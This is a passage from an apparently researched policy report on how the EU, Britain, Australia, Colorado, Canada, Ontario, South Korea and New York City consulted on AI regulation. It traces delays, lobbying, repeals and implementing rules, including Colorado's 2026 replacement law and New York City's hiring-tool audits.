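| Subject | Act, 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Amended Act, July 2026 |
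|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties once standards or other support exist, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | The same approach, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Staff's knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | The Commission and member states should encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
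| AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned, from 2 December 2026 |

The amendments delay the duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, but keep most of the duties. The EU also added a ban on nudification apps, which had become widespread since the Act passed.

The delay will still have some lasting effects. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. A recruitment tool launched in late 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules for years, whereas under the original timetable its maker would have had to comply from the start. Every month of delay allows more such systems into use, which is the entrenchment that worried Collingridge.

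*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, criticises the amendments from the other side. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only delayed the problem. If she is right, companies will ask for another postponement in 2027, and the Act will prove less durable than it looks today.

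It's hard to blame the delay on the 2020 consultation. Civil society groups had warned in their answers that authorities might lack resources, which is close to what went wrong. Early consultation can thus identify a problem that lawmakers then fail to solve. The missing standards probably weren't the only reason for the amendments. The Commission presented the amendments as part of a wider programme, also covering data protection and cybersecurity, to cut the burden of regulation and make Europe more competitive.

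### How the EU consulted on the delay

The Commission consulted several times before it proposed the Digital Omnibus:

- In spring and summer 2025 it ran three consultations on AI adoption, cybersecurity and data, each with some questions about simplifying the rules. Together they drew 718 responses.
- From mid-September to mid-October it asked for evidence on the whole simplification package and received 513 responses.
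- Over roughly the same weeks it surveyed small and medium-sized companies, and 106 replied.
- Officials also held many private meetings with interested groups during the year.

These figures overstate how many people commented on the AI Act, because the package also covered other laws. The Commission published its proposal 36 days after the call for evidence closed, which left little time for the answers to change it. In 2020 the Commission had asked whether AI needed a law, but in 2025 it mostly asked how to make existing rules easier to follow, a question more likely to attract companies than people worried about how AI might affect them.

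The Commission also didn't prepare an impact assessment, the study of alternatives that normally accompanies a major proposal. It argued that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. This is difficult to accept for the postponement, because the Commission could have proposed a shorter delay, a fixed date or no delay at all. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates over the Commission's flexible ones.

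The European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for similar shortcuts on other urgent proposals. *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals* concerned laws on companies' supply chains, farm subsidies and migrant smuggling. The Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the supply-chain draft, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman points to procedural shortcomings in Commission’s drafting*. The Ombudsman's findings, announced eight days after the Commission proposed the AI amendments, did not cover the AI proposal. The Commission consulted more on AI than in those cases, but it also faced a deadline, since the high-risk duties would start in August 2026 unless the EU acted first.

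The European Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026, but a dispute about the list of product-safety laws in the AI Act delayed a deal expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament gave final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed by the end of that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments entered into force six days before the original duties would have applied.

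The binding date mostly led legislators to agree on a postponement, rather than pushing companies to offer concessions as expected under the bargaining argument for legislating first. In the negotiations, supporters of the Act did win the new ban and keep part of the duty on staff training. But companies that expected the delay had less reason to prepare, and those that had prepared on time gained nothing from it.

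### Britain's white paper

The British government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Respondents could therefore comment on chatbots like it, which had not been possible in the EU's 2020 consultation. Instead of a general law, the government proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines, competition and data protection, apply five principles in their own areas. It suggested it might later give regulators a legal duty to take the principles into account.

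The UK consultation closed in June 2023 with 409 written responses. The government's reply in February 2024 kept the five principles, which cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. The government put off the legal duty on regulators until it had seen how they managed without one.

Labour won the election in July 2024 and promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but no general AI law has followed. In early 2025 Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit and announced a more deregulatory approach. The government also held a separate consultation on AI and copyright.

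There was no British AI bill for the consultation to stop, and the government didn't want one. People who favoured legislation were arguing against the document's purpose, as critics of President Trump's AI action plan were. Supporters of consulting before drafting say it should keep open the option of no new law. The British consultation did so, but the government had already settled on that option for the time being.

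### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia went further towards legislation. After its 2023 discussion paper, the government accepted that existing law did not sufficiently address the risks of AI. In September 2024 it published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. The guardrails included testing, human oversight, record-keeping, a way for people to challenge decisions, and an assessment to certify compliance. The government took comments on the proposal for four weeks.

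The paper did not contain a draft bill, so this consultation also came before drafting. It offered three ways to make the guardrails binding: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that would change them, or passing a single AI Act. It also gave respondents a detailed list of proposed duties to criticise.

But the government did not turn the answers into a bill. The governing party won the May 2025 election, and a new minister took over the subject. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until reviews of existing law were complete. In December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan, which left out the mandatory guardrails. The plan relies instead on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to monitor risks and advise the regulators.

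Australia's government probably gave the best account of public comments in Aaronson and Moreno's comparison, and it held two open consultations in 18 months. It also had a continuous majority, but it did not produce a law. In the two and a half years between the first discussion paper and the plan, opponents had time to organise and the government's priorities shifted towards investment and productivity. Officials may also have changed their minds after looking closely at existing law. The public record of the consultations doesn't show which of these mattered more.

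### The laws that never appeared

The British and Australian cases make it hard to compare how long laws last. Such a comparison includes Colorado's repeal of its AI statute, a failure for legislating first, but leaves out the guardrails Australia abandoned after consulting first, because they never became law.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose ten governments consult before drafting an AI law and ten legislate first. In each group, five have solid political support for the law and five have weak support. Every law with solid support lasts, and every law with weak support falls within five years.

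- Among the governments that legislate first, all ten pass a law and five of the laws survive, a survival rate of 50%.
- Among those that consult first, the five with weak support give up during the consultation. The other five pass laws, and all of these survive, a rate of 100%.

Each group ends up with five lasting laws, so timing only changed whether the weak projects failed before or after enactment. Early consultation appears to double a law's chances of lasting, and researchers who looked only at enacted laws could not discover that the totals are equal.

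The EU also consulted early on a proposal that did not become law. The 2020 questionnaire asked whether member states should adapt their liability rules, which decide who pays when AI causes harm, and 63% of those who answered wanted some change. After a further consultation, the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The AI Act and the failed directive both followed the 2020 consultation, but only the Act appears in lists of AI laws.

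One remedy is to measure from the date a government first consults the public, and to check after a fixed number of years which duties companies have to obey. By this measure the EU looks much slower. It first consulted the public in February 2020, and its first high-risk duties will start in December 2027, nearly eight years later. Its bans on certain uses took five years. Britain has no general duties almost four years after its white paper, and Australia has none three and a half years after its discussion paper.

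Counting this way treats the absence of a law as a failure, which is unfair if a consultation shows that a country doesn't need one. It also ignores political differences. Von der Leyen had promised legislation before the EU's questionnaire opened, the British government had decided against it before consulting, and the Australian government leaned towards it and then turned away. Since all three consulted first, what each government wanted at the time predicts the result better than when it consulted.

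## Colorado's AI Act, enacted first and negotiated afterwards

Unlike the EU, Britain and Australia, Colorado did most of its bargaining after enacting its AI law. Senate Bill 24-205, a broad law enacted in May 2024, gave companies until February 2026 to comply. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, healthcare and similar matters. Companies that built these systems (developers) or used them (deployers) had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

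### Four weeks before the vote

Colorado consulted on a published draft, though briefly. The bill went to the Senate's judiciary committee and the House committee on state, civic, military and veterans affairs, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Colorado's committees take public testimony on bills, so anyone following this one could object to it. Some people asked for precise changes, such as dropping the requirement that developers explain how to monitor a system that another company runs.

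The sponsors introduced the bill on 10 April and the legislature passed it on 8 May. China's internet regulator allowed about the same time just for comments on its generative AI rules, while Colorado's four weeks also had to cover amendments and votes in two chambers. There seems to have been no open consultation before the sponsors wrote the bill.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024 and at the same time published his "reservations", including a fear that it would "deter competition in an open market" (Woodruff, 2026, *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*). He also worried about Colorado "going it alone" (The Gazette, 2026). In June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsors called for changes in a joint letter (Simon, *Colorado's AI Act*).

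Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Within weeks of its signing, companies knew that the attorney general, the governor and the sponsors all expected it to change. This weakened the argument that legislating first gives lawmakers bargaining power, even before the talks began.

### The task force and its four classes of issue

A 26-member task force, including four legislators, met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's main sponsor, chaired it. The members included the heads of the state's chamber of commerce and technology association, as well as people from Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The task force posted its presentations and meeting summaries online, but its agendas list no session for ordinary Coloradans. On 21 October it heard ten presentations from companies and business groups, including Amazon,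 Google and Microsoft, and three from the public interest side.

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes into four classes:

- Issues on which everyone seemed to agree. There were only a handful, all fairly minor.
- Issues on which people agreed that there was a problem but not on the wording, such as which decisions count as "consequential" and when companies must assess a system's impact.
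- Issues tied to other parts of the law. The two sides couldn't settle the definition of algorithmic discrimination, for example, without knowing which duties would follow from it.
- Issues of firm disagreement. The report gives seven examples, including whether to keep the duty of care at all.

The task force made no substantive recommendations on the fourth class and asked everyone to keep talking. Its five months of meetings had produced a good description of the dispute, which legislators could have used before they voted. Both sides wanted some changes to the law. Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado's AI law* describes a briefing in which consumer, labour and civil liberties groups defended the law but also listed tweaks it needed.

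### Two failed rewrites in 2025

In the spring of 2025, Rodriguez introduced SB 318, a bill to amend the law. It would have exempted some young, small developers but also required deployers to consider more risks in their impact assessments, including violations of labour law, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Rodriguez withdrew the bill when few of the people in the talks backed it, The Sum & Substance reports. Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the 2024 law, then talked until time ran out to block a last-minute attempt to postpone the law.

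Polis, Weiser and four other leading Democrats kept pressing for a delay, and Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session in August. Simon describes four competing bills and cites an Axios count showing that more than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill alone. That bill would have replaced the law with one centred on disclosure. According to Government Technology, more than 50 civil society groups supported the bill.

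By Sunday 24 August the leading Democrats thought they had a deal. Rodriguez had dropped a requirement that companies tell a rejected person which 20 personal characteristics had most influenced the decision, and he had offered a three-month delay. The deal failed over joint and several liability, under which someone who suffered discrimination could claim the full damages from either the developer or the deployer. An amendment by Rodriguez had removed the exceptions that protected some companies from this. He withdrew it when the technology industry objected, but the deal had already collapsed. He then replaced his 13-page bill with one that only moved the date the Act takes effect, from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

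Simon took the outcome as proof that the law was resilient, since its opponents had won only a four-month delay. He predicted that wholesale changes would become practically impossible as the new date approached, but the legislature repealed the law less than nine months later. Surviving several attacks is apparently weak evidence that a law will last, especially when each attack results in a later deadline and another round of talks.

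### The governor's closed group

In October 2025 Polis convened a private working group of 18 members. Woodruff reports that Polis did so on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and that the Chamber had proposed a similar format. In March 2026 the group published a complete bill, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). The text is labelled version "Kilo", the eleventh word in the radio alphabet, which suggests about ten earlier drafts that outsiders could not comment on.

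Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously. Titone said there were "many caveats" behind the votes, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). Loren Furman, president of the state Chamber and a member of the group, was pleased with how the group had dealt with liability and that it gave individuals no new right to sue.

Rodriguez introduced the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026, 12 days before the session ended. Although the working group's text had been public since March, the bill itself got even less time in the legislature than the 2024 law had. Legislators still changed a few points:

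- They cut the time companies have to correct a violation from 90 days to 60.
- They made void any contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto its business partner. The working group had left such contracts alone.
- Rodriguez added a clause making clear that businesses exempt from the state's privacy law must still let people correct their data.

All three made the bill a little stricter. The open part of the process was short, but it seems to have helped the people the law protects more than it helped companies. Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

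### xAI's lawsuit and the pause in enforcement

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, while the working group's text still had no sponsor. xAI made six constitutional claims, arguing among other things that the 2024 law burdened free speech and forced developers to promote the state's views on racial justice. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law itself caused discrimination because companies would adjust their systems by race or sex to avoid unequal results.

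Weiser did not defend the law in court at that stage. He and xAI asked for a pause, and on 27 April the judge ordered him not to enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any law that replaced it in the same session, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

### How the new law settled the seven disputes

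The replacement drops the term "high-risk artificial intelligence" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. The next table covers the seven firm disagreements from the task force's report. The details come mainly from *SB 189* (2026), a comparison by task force member Tatiana Rice, and from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

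| Disputed issue | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems count | A "substantial factor", meaning one used in a decision and capable of altering the outcome | Output must "materially influence" the decision, so it must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Removed. Existing discrimination law applies, with fault divided between developer and deployer |
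| Small-business exemption | Deployers with fewer than 50 employees exempt from some duties | Removed |
| Chance to correct violations | No fixed period, but correcting a violation could form part of a legal defence | 60 days where correction is possible, until 2030, but not for knowing or repeated violations |
| Trade secrets | Protected from disclosure | Still protected, along with source code and model weights |
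| Right to appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Attorney general's rules and start date | Rules optional, law due in February 2026 | Some rules compulsory, with both rules and law due by 1 January 2027 |

Companies gained most from the removal of the duty of care. Under the 2024 law, an employer using software to rank job applicants would have had to look for bias whether or not anyone complained. Now a rejected applicant has to bring a claim under older discrimination law, although the employer must give her more information to start with. Small businesses lost their exemption, but the legislature also abolished the main duties they had been exempt from.

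Rice's comparison lists 12 duties in the 2024 law, four for developers and eight for deployers. Three remain, all in narrower form: developers must inform deployers about their systems, deployers must notify people that they use one, and people have certain rights after a decision goes against them. The dropped duties include risk management programmes, yearly impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. Another, telling people that they are dealing with an AI, returned in part through a separate 2026 law on chatbots. By this rough count, a quarter of the original duties survived. The share would be lower if the duty of care, which was also dropped, were given more weight than a notice.

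Consumer groups disagreed about the result. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of labour and progressive groups, told Woodruff it was "cautiously optimistic". The privacy group EPIC was more critical. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), it listed the safety and testing duties that the legislature removed and complained that many industries likely to use such systems are exempt.

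### The Stanford poll and the final law

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's overview of its October 2025 poll lists the subjects participants discussed but not how much support each received, so readers can use it only to compare those subjects with the final law.

- Legal responsibilities of developers and deployers. This part of the law changed most, since the duty of care and impact assessments went.
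- Consumer rights. People keep the rights to an explanation, a correction and a human review, but mostly after an adverse decision.
- Work. Hiring is still covered. Rice thinks the new wording may leave out decisions about people who already have a job.
- Healthcare. Most providers and insurers that come under federal health privacy law are exempt, except when they use such technology to decide who gets financial help.
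- Housing. Decisions about housing remain covered.

Even if a large majority had supported the duty of care, legislators would not have learned whether people preferred the old law to the new one, because the participants discussed the 2024 proposals and the replacement didn't exist until five months later. Politicians were choosing between a narrower law in 2027 and a broader one that the governor, the attorney general and the federal government didn't want. Stanford could have asked about that choice if it had held the poll in April 2026. The accounts of the March agreement by KUNC and The Sum & Substance don't mention the poll, and neither does Woodruff's report on the bill, so the poll probably had little influence.

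### Which cause mattered most

xAI's lawsuit may explain why the bill passed so easily. The judge paused enforcement of the original law four days before Rodriguez introduced the bill, so voting against repeal would have meant defending a law that nobody was going to enforce that summer. The lawsuit can't explain what the new law contains, because the working group had published the text weeks before xAI sued.

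In December 2025, two months into the working group's talks, President Trump signed an order that criticised Colorado's law by name and created a task force to sue over state AI laws. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, think the repeal was probably a response to these developments. But Rodriguez had already proposed replacing the law with disclosure rules in August 2025, so federal pressure seems to have hastened a retreat that had already begun. Arnold & Porter reported that the Federal Trade Commission objected to the narrower law too.

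Industry lobbying fits the dates better, because it began with the bill and never stopped. The clearest evidence is what companies gained by refusing the August 2025 deal:

| | Deal of August 2025 | Law of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from the original date | 3 months | 11 months |
| Liability | Either company could owe the full damages | Each company pays according to its fault |

Polis convened the final talks, and his doubts about state regulation of AI helped the companies a great deal. According to EPIC, he had publicly supported a ten-year federal ban on such regulation.

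Negotiating after enactment probably made the reversal more visible without being its main cause. The same companies would have opposed the same clauses before a vote, and the legislature might then have passed something like the 2026 law two years sooner, or passed nothing. Consumer groups did win notices, corrections and human review in the talks, which gives the bargaining argument some support.

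But their bargaining position weakened with every postponement. In August 2025 the law was about five months from taking effect, and industry could still leave the talks. By May 2026 the law had no enforcement date. Colorado is only a partial test of legislating first, because its leaders never let enforcement begin.

The two years also had drawbacks. Simon advised companies in 2025 to go on preparing impact assessments and risk programmes, and the new law requires neither. Because the 2024 law never took effect, nobody learned how it would have worked. Some blamed the law for the software company Palantir's move from Denver to Miami in early 2026, while supporters expected it to prevent discrimination. The negotiators had only predictions to go on, much as they would have before the vote, whereas a consultation after the rules applied could have drawn on complaints, compliance costs and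 court cases.

### The attorney general's rulemaking

Weiser's office has consulted on the implementing rules in a more conventional order. Before drafting them, it took comments from 15 June to 13 July 2026, with a paper of background and questions to guide commenters, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). It published draft rules on 11 August, issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October, the day the comment period was due to close.

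Many early comments asked the Colorado Department of Law to explain "materially influence", which determines how many systems the law covers. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two options. If a loan officer considers both an AI risk score and the applicant's bank statements, the broader option treats the score as a material influence unless its effect was trivial. Under the narrower option, the score may not qualify if the bank statements played a significantly larger role.

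The October draft adopts the narrower option, which treats an output as minimal if it is not a "substantial factor". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) supports this option on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The task force had listed the definition of "substantial factor" among its firm disagreements in February 2025, and the legislature had removed the phrase from the statute's main test. The draft brings the dispute back in a regulation, where far fewer people would notice it.

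The result of this consultation is unusually easy to trace, since the office published both options, asked which was better and then picked one. But the draft doesn't give business everything. If the loan officer saw the score before making a decision that agreed with it, the rules presume that the score mattered unless the lender shows otherwise. Crenshaw objects that a careful officer may reach the same answer independently. He also opposes a rule that would make companies name the sources of their personal data, including particular data brokers, where the statute refers to "types, categories, and sources".

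Business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked at the hearing for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants at least 12 months after the final rules. The office has kept the 1 January 2027 date but says it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay argued against the business groups. EPIC's lawyer, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

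Weiser must adopt the compulsory rules before 1 January, days before he leaves office, so his successor will decide how strictly to apply them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that both large and small organisations will then have to comply. But the judge's order of 27 April still protects companies. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for its injunction, and by mid-November the court's docket showed no request. Unless the court lifts the order or rules very quickly, Colorado's second AI law will take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it.

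## Consultation after the text was written in Canada, South Korea and New York City

Before the negotiations began, Colorado's legislators had at least spelled out what companies must do. Canada's government, South Korea's National Assembly and New York City's council each left important parts of an AI law for officials to fill in, and much of the public consultation was to happen then. Canada's bill died before reaching that stage. South Korea's law took effect on time, and New York's is in force, though few employers visibly comply with it.

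### Canada's skeleton bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, as part of a larger bill that also rewrote the privacy rules for businesses. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, report that the government held no public consultation before introducing AIDA, and that the Act surprised Canada's AI researchers. The closest thing to an early consultation was a series of 30 round tables on digital policy, with 580 participants, held in 2018, four years before any federal bill mentioned AI.

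AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it didn't say which systems those were. Lawyers call this kind of law a skeleton bill, and it normally works in four steps:

1. Parliament approves the duties in outline, the penalties and a power to make regulations.
2. The ministry consults on whom the duties should cover and what they should require.
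3. It publishes draft regulations, takes comments and revises them.
4. The cabinet approves the regulations, usually without another vote in parliament, and the duties begin.

This has an advantage in regulating AI, because a cabinet can change a regulation much faster than a parliament can amend a statute. But legislators vote before anyone knows who will have to comply, so companies can't estimate their costs and people who want protection can't tell whether they will get it.

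The ministry in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, aimed to hold "extensive consultations" once the bill had become law. Future of Good's *New documents show how 'civil society' contributed to draft AI and privacy legislation* reports this from more than 300 pages of ministry papers that the researcher Blair Attard-Frost obtained. The ministry also said it would concentrate on education and voluntary compliance in the first years.

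The ministry held over 300 meetings about the bill while parliament considered it. All were by invitation, and only nine were with civil society groups. Future of Good still describes those groups as key participants. Both can be true because the papers record what civil society asked for but don't show how often officials listened to it. The groups asked about banning some uses of AI and wanted the proposed AI commissioner to be more independent of the government. The minister would have appointed the commissioner and decided how much power to delegate. Companies worried about who would be liable when several firms had worked on one system, and about a "potential chill on innovation".

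### The minister's amendments and the end of AIDA

In September 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, appeared before the parliamentary committee studying the bill and unexpectedly announced a series of amendments. The committee did not receive the full wording until the end of November. The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact system, including AI used in hiring, healthcare and policing, which answered the complaint that nobody could tell what the bill covered.

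The amendments changed AIDA substantially, after more than a year of outside criticism. But witnesses who had prepared to discuss one text had to comment on another that they hadn't yet seen. The amendments also didn't satisfy critics who objected that the ministry would both promote and regulate AI, or that workers' rights were missing. In April 2024 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association joined other groups in asking the government to withdraw AIDA.

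The committee had not finished its work when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and the parliamentary session ended, which killed the bill along with 25 others. AIDA had been before parliament for two and a half years, and the consultation on its regulations never began.

Canada has since consulted the public at an earlier stage, but on a strategy, which is less binding than a law. In October 2025 the federal government gave people 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy, while an appointed task force advised it separately. Respondents could say they wanted a law, but there was no bill for them to comment on.

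### Ontario's Bill 194

The government of Ontario, Canada, introduced a bill on cybersecurity and the public sector's use of AI on 13 May 2024 and accepted comments on it from that day until 11 June. The province's privacy commissioner, its law reform commission and several experts sent detailed replies, and a legislative committee later took further comments.

The bill passed largely unchanged, according to Open North, a Canadian nonprofit that works on data governance. Open North had submitted comments itself, so it isn't a neutral judge of their merit. It says the responses almost uniformly called for large changes, including independent oversight of public AI systems, and that the government never explained why it rejected them.

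Ontario had consulted the public early. In 2022 it held what Open North calls an excellent public engagement on trustworthy AI, which produced a set of principles, but those principles didn't appear in Bill 194.

Bill 194 also left much of its substance to regulations. Its preamble included a promise to consult public bodies, Indigenous partners and AI experts on those regulations, but the list left out the general public, and the operative part of the bill doesn't require any consultation.

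### South Korea's decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, to take effect on 22 January 2026, according to Baker Botts, a law firm. The Act places safety duties on the most powerful models and other duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used where they could seriously affect people's lives or rights, and one system can fall under both sets. The Act left the thresholds and many details to guidelines and an enforcement decree, an implementing rule that the government approves.

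The Ministry of Science and ICT published its first draft package on 8 September 2025 under the slogan "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. By then, about two-thirds of the time between the act's enactment and the date it took effect had passed. The criticism in Yoo (2025), *South Korea's draft AI law decree fails to quell doubts, concerns*, is that key definitions were still vague and that businesses would have only weeks to prepare once the ministry had settled the text.

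A revised draft followed on 12 November, with 40 days for comments. The ministry said that it had drawn on the views of industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries. That covers nearly everyone, so it doesn't help to identify who influenced what. The clearest change between the drafts concerned penalties:

- The September version mentioned a possible guidance or grace period, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.
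- The November announcement promised that the ministry would impose no fines for at least a year (South Korea’s Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*).

Some companies had wanted the government to suspend the duties themselves. It only delayed the fines, but a duty without a fine is much less of a burden. Civil society groups objected to the delay and to the decree's limited scope, but the grace period was still in place when the Act took effect (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network, a Korean campaign group, complained that the Act bans nothing, whereas the EU's law prohibits several uses of AI (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*). Comments on the decree could not have changed this, because a ministry can't use implementing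 rules to add prohibitions that parliament left out.

The comment period closed on 22 December, a month before the Act took effect. In that month the ministry had to read the comments, revise the text and get the government's approval, which left little time for more than small corrections.

### Fines that haven't started

Even without the grace period, the Act's penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. A company can be fined only if it fails to give users a required notice, disobeys an order to correct a violation, or is a large foreign firm that hasn't appointed a local representative (Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*). For most duties, then, the ministry has to find a violation and issue an order, and the company has to disobey it, before a fine is possible.

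*South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the decree neutralised the Act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It describes the grace period as lasting several years, although the ministry promised only a minimum of one year. It also quotes ministry documents describing the intended effect as identical to a regulatory moratorium, which supports its main point, at least while the grace period lasts.

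The ministry argues that companies need time to learn the rules. It planned a support centre to advise them and said it would use feedback from the guidance period to improve later guidelines (Asia Business Daily). This adds a consultation after the rules apply. Companies will probably supply most of that feedback, because people who get unfair results from a high-impact system may not know that the system or the centre exists.

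There is little experience with the Act so far. If the ministry keeps its word, no company should face a fine before late January 2027. The National Assembly has already amended part of the Act, and the government has approved a revised decree to match, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act*. The Act survived a change of president in 2025, but it is harder to say whether both main parties will still support it once it costs companies money.

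### New York City's definition of a hiring tool

New York City's council enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, but not ordinary software such as spreadsheets and junk email filters (New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021)).

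The audit compares selection rates between groups. If 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants get through, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection illustrated its rules with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that example, Asian women had an impact ratio of 0.33. Local Law 144 would not stop an employer from publishing that result and continuing to use the tool.

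The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define "substantially assist". It published a draft in September 2022, held a hearing, published a second draft in December, held another hearing in January 2023 and adopted the final rules in April. The table compares the first draft, from the department's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), with the final text in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

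| Subject | First draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| When a tool "substantially assists" a decision | Its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules or modifies a conclusion reached by other means | The same, without "or modifies" |
| Software that counts as AI | The computer helps choose the inputs and their weights, and developers refine them with training and test data or by cross-validation | The refinement condition is gone |
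| How to compare groups' scores | Each group's average score | The share of each group that scores above the overall median |
| Independent auditor | Someone not involved in using or developing the tool | Must also have no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or the vendor |
| Applicants of unknown race or sex | No requirement | The employer must publish how many there were |
| Very small groups | No exception | The auditor may leave out groups under 2% of the data |

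Only the first change clearly narrowed the law's coverage, and the second widened it. Most of the narrowing was already in the first draft. For example, the law covers a tool if an employer gives its score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and references 30%. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer covers the tool, although it still helps to decide who gets the job.

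*Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law, found that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition. If that lobbying succeeded, it must have done so mostly before September 2022, because the public hearings led to the removal of only two words from the test.

The researchers also analysed 46 comments from the January 2023 round. Thirteen came from civil society organisations and seven from developers of AI systems, with others from law firms, auditors and hiring platforms. Unions hardly took part, and only a few comments described in detail what the rules would mean for job seekers. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, while industry wanted to keep it. The department kept the test. It could have defined the phrase more broadly but couldn't have deleted it, because it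 came from the council's statute.

Some requests from employers failed too. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, asked for healthcare to be exempt from the rules and objected to the ten-day wait. The final rules kept the wait and gave hospitals no exemption. Comments on method seem to have had more effect. Holistic AI, an auditing firm, raised the problem of small samples, and the next version included the exception for very small groups (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*). The firm also warned that the calculation based on the median could mislead when scores cluster at two extremes, but the department kept it.

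### What employers did

New York City began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, after two postponements. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell how many of the other employers are breaking the law. An employer that posted no report might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" hiring decisions, or might be hiding a bad result.

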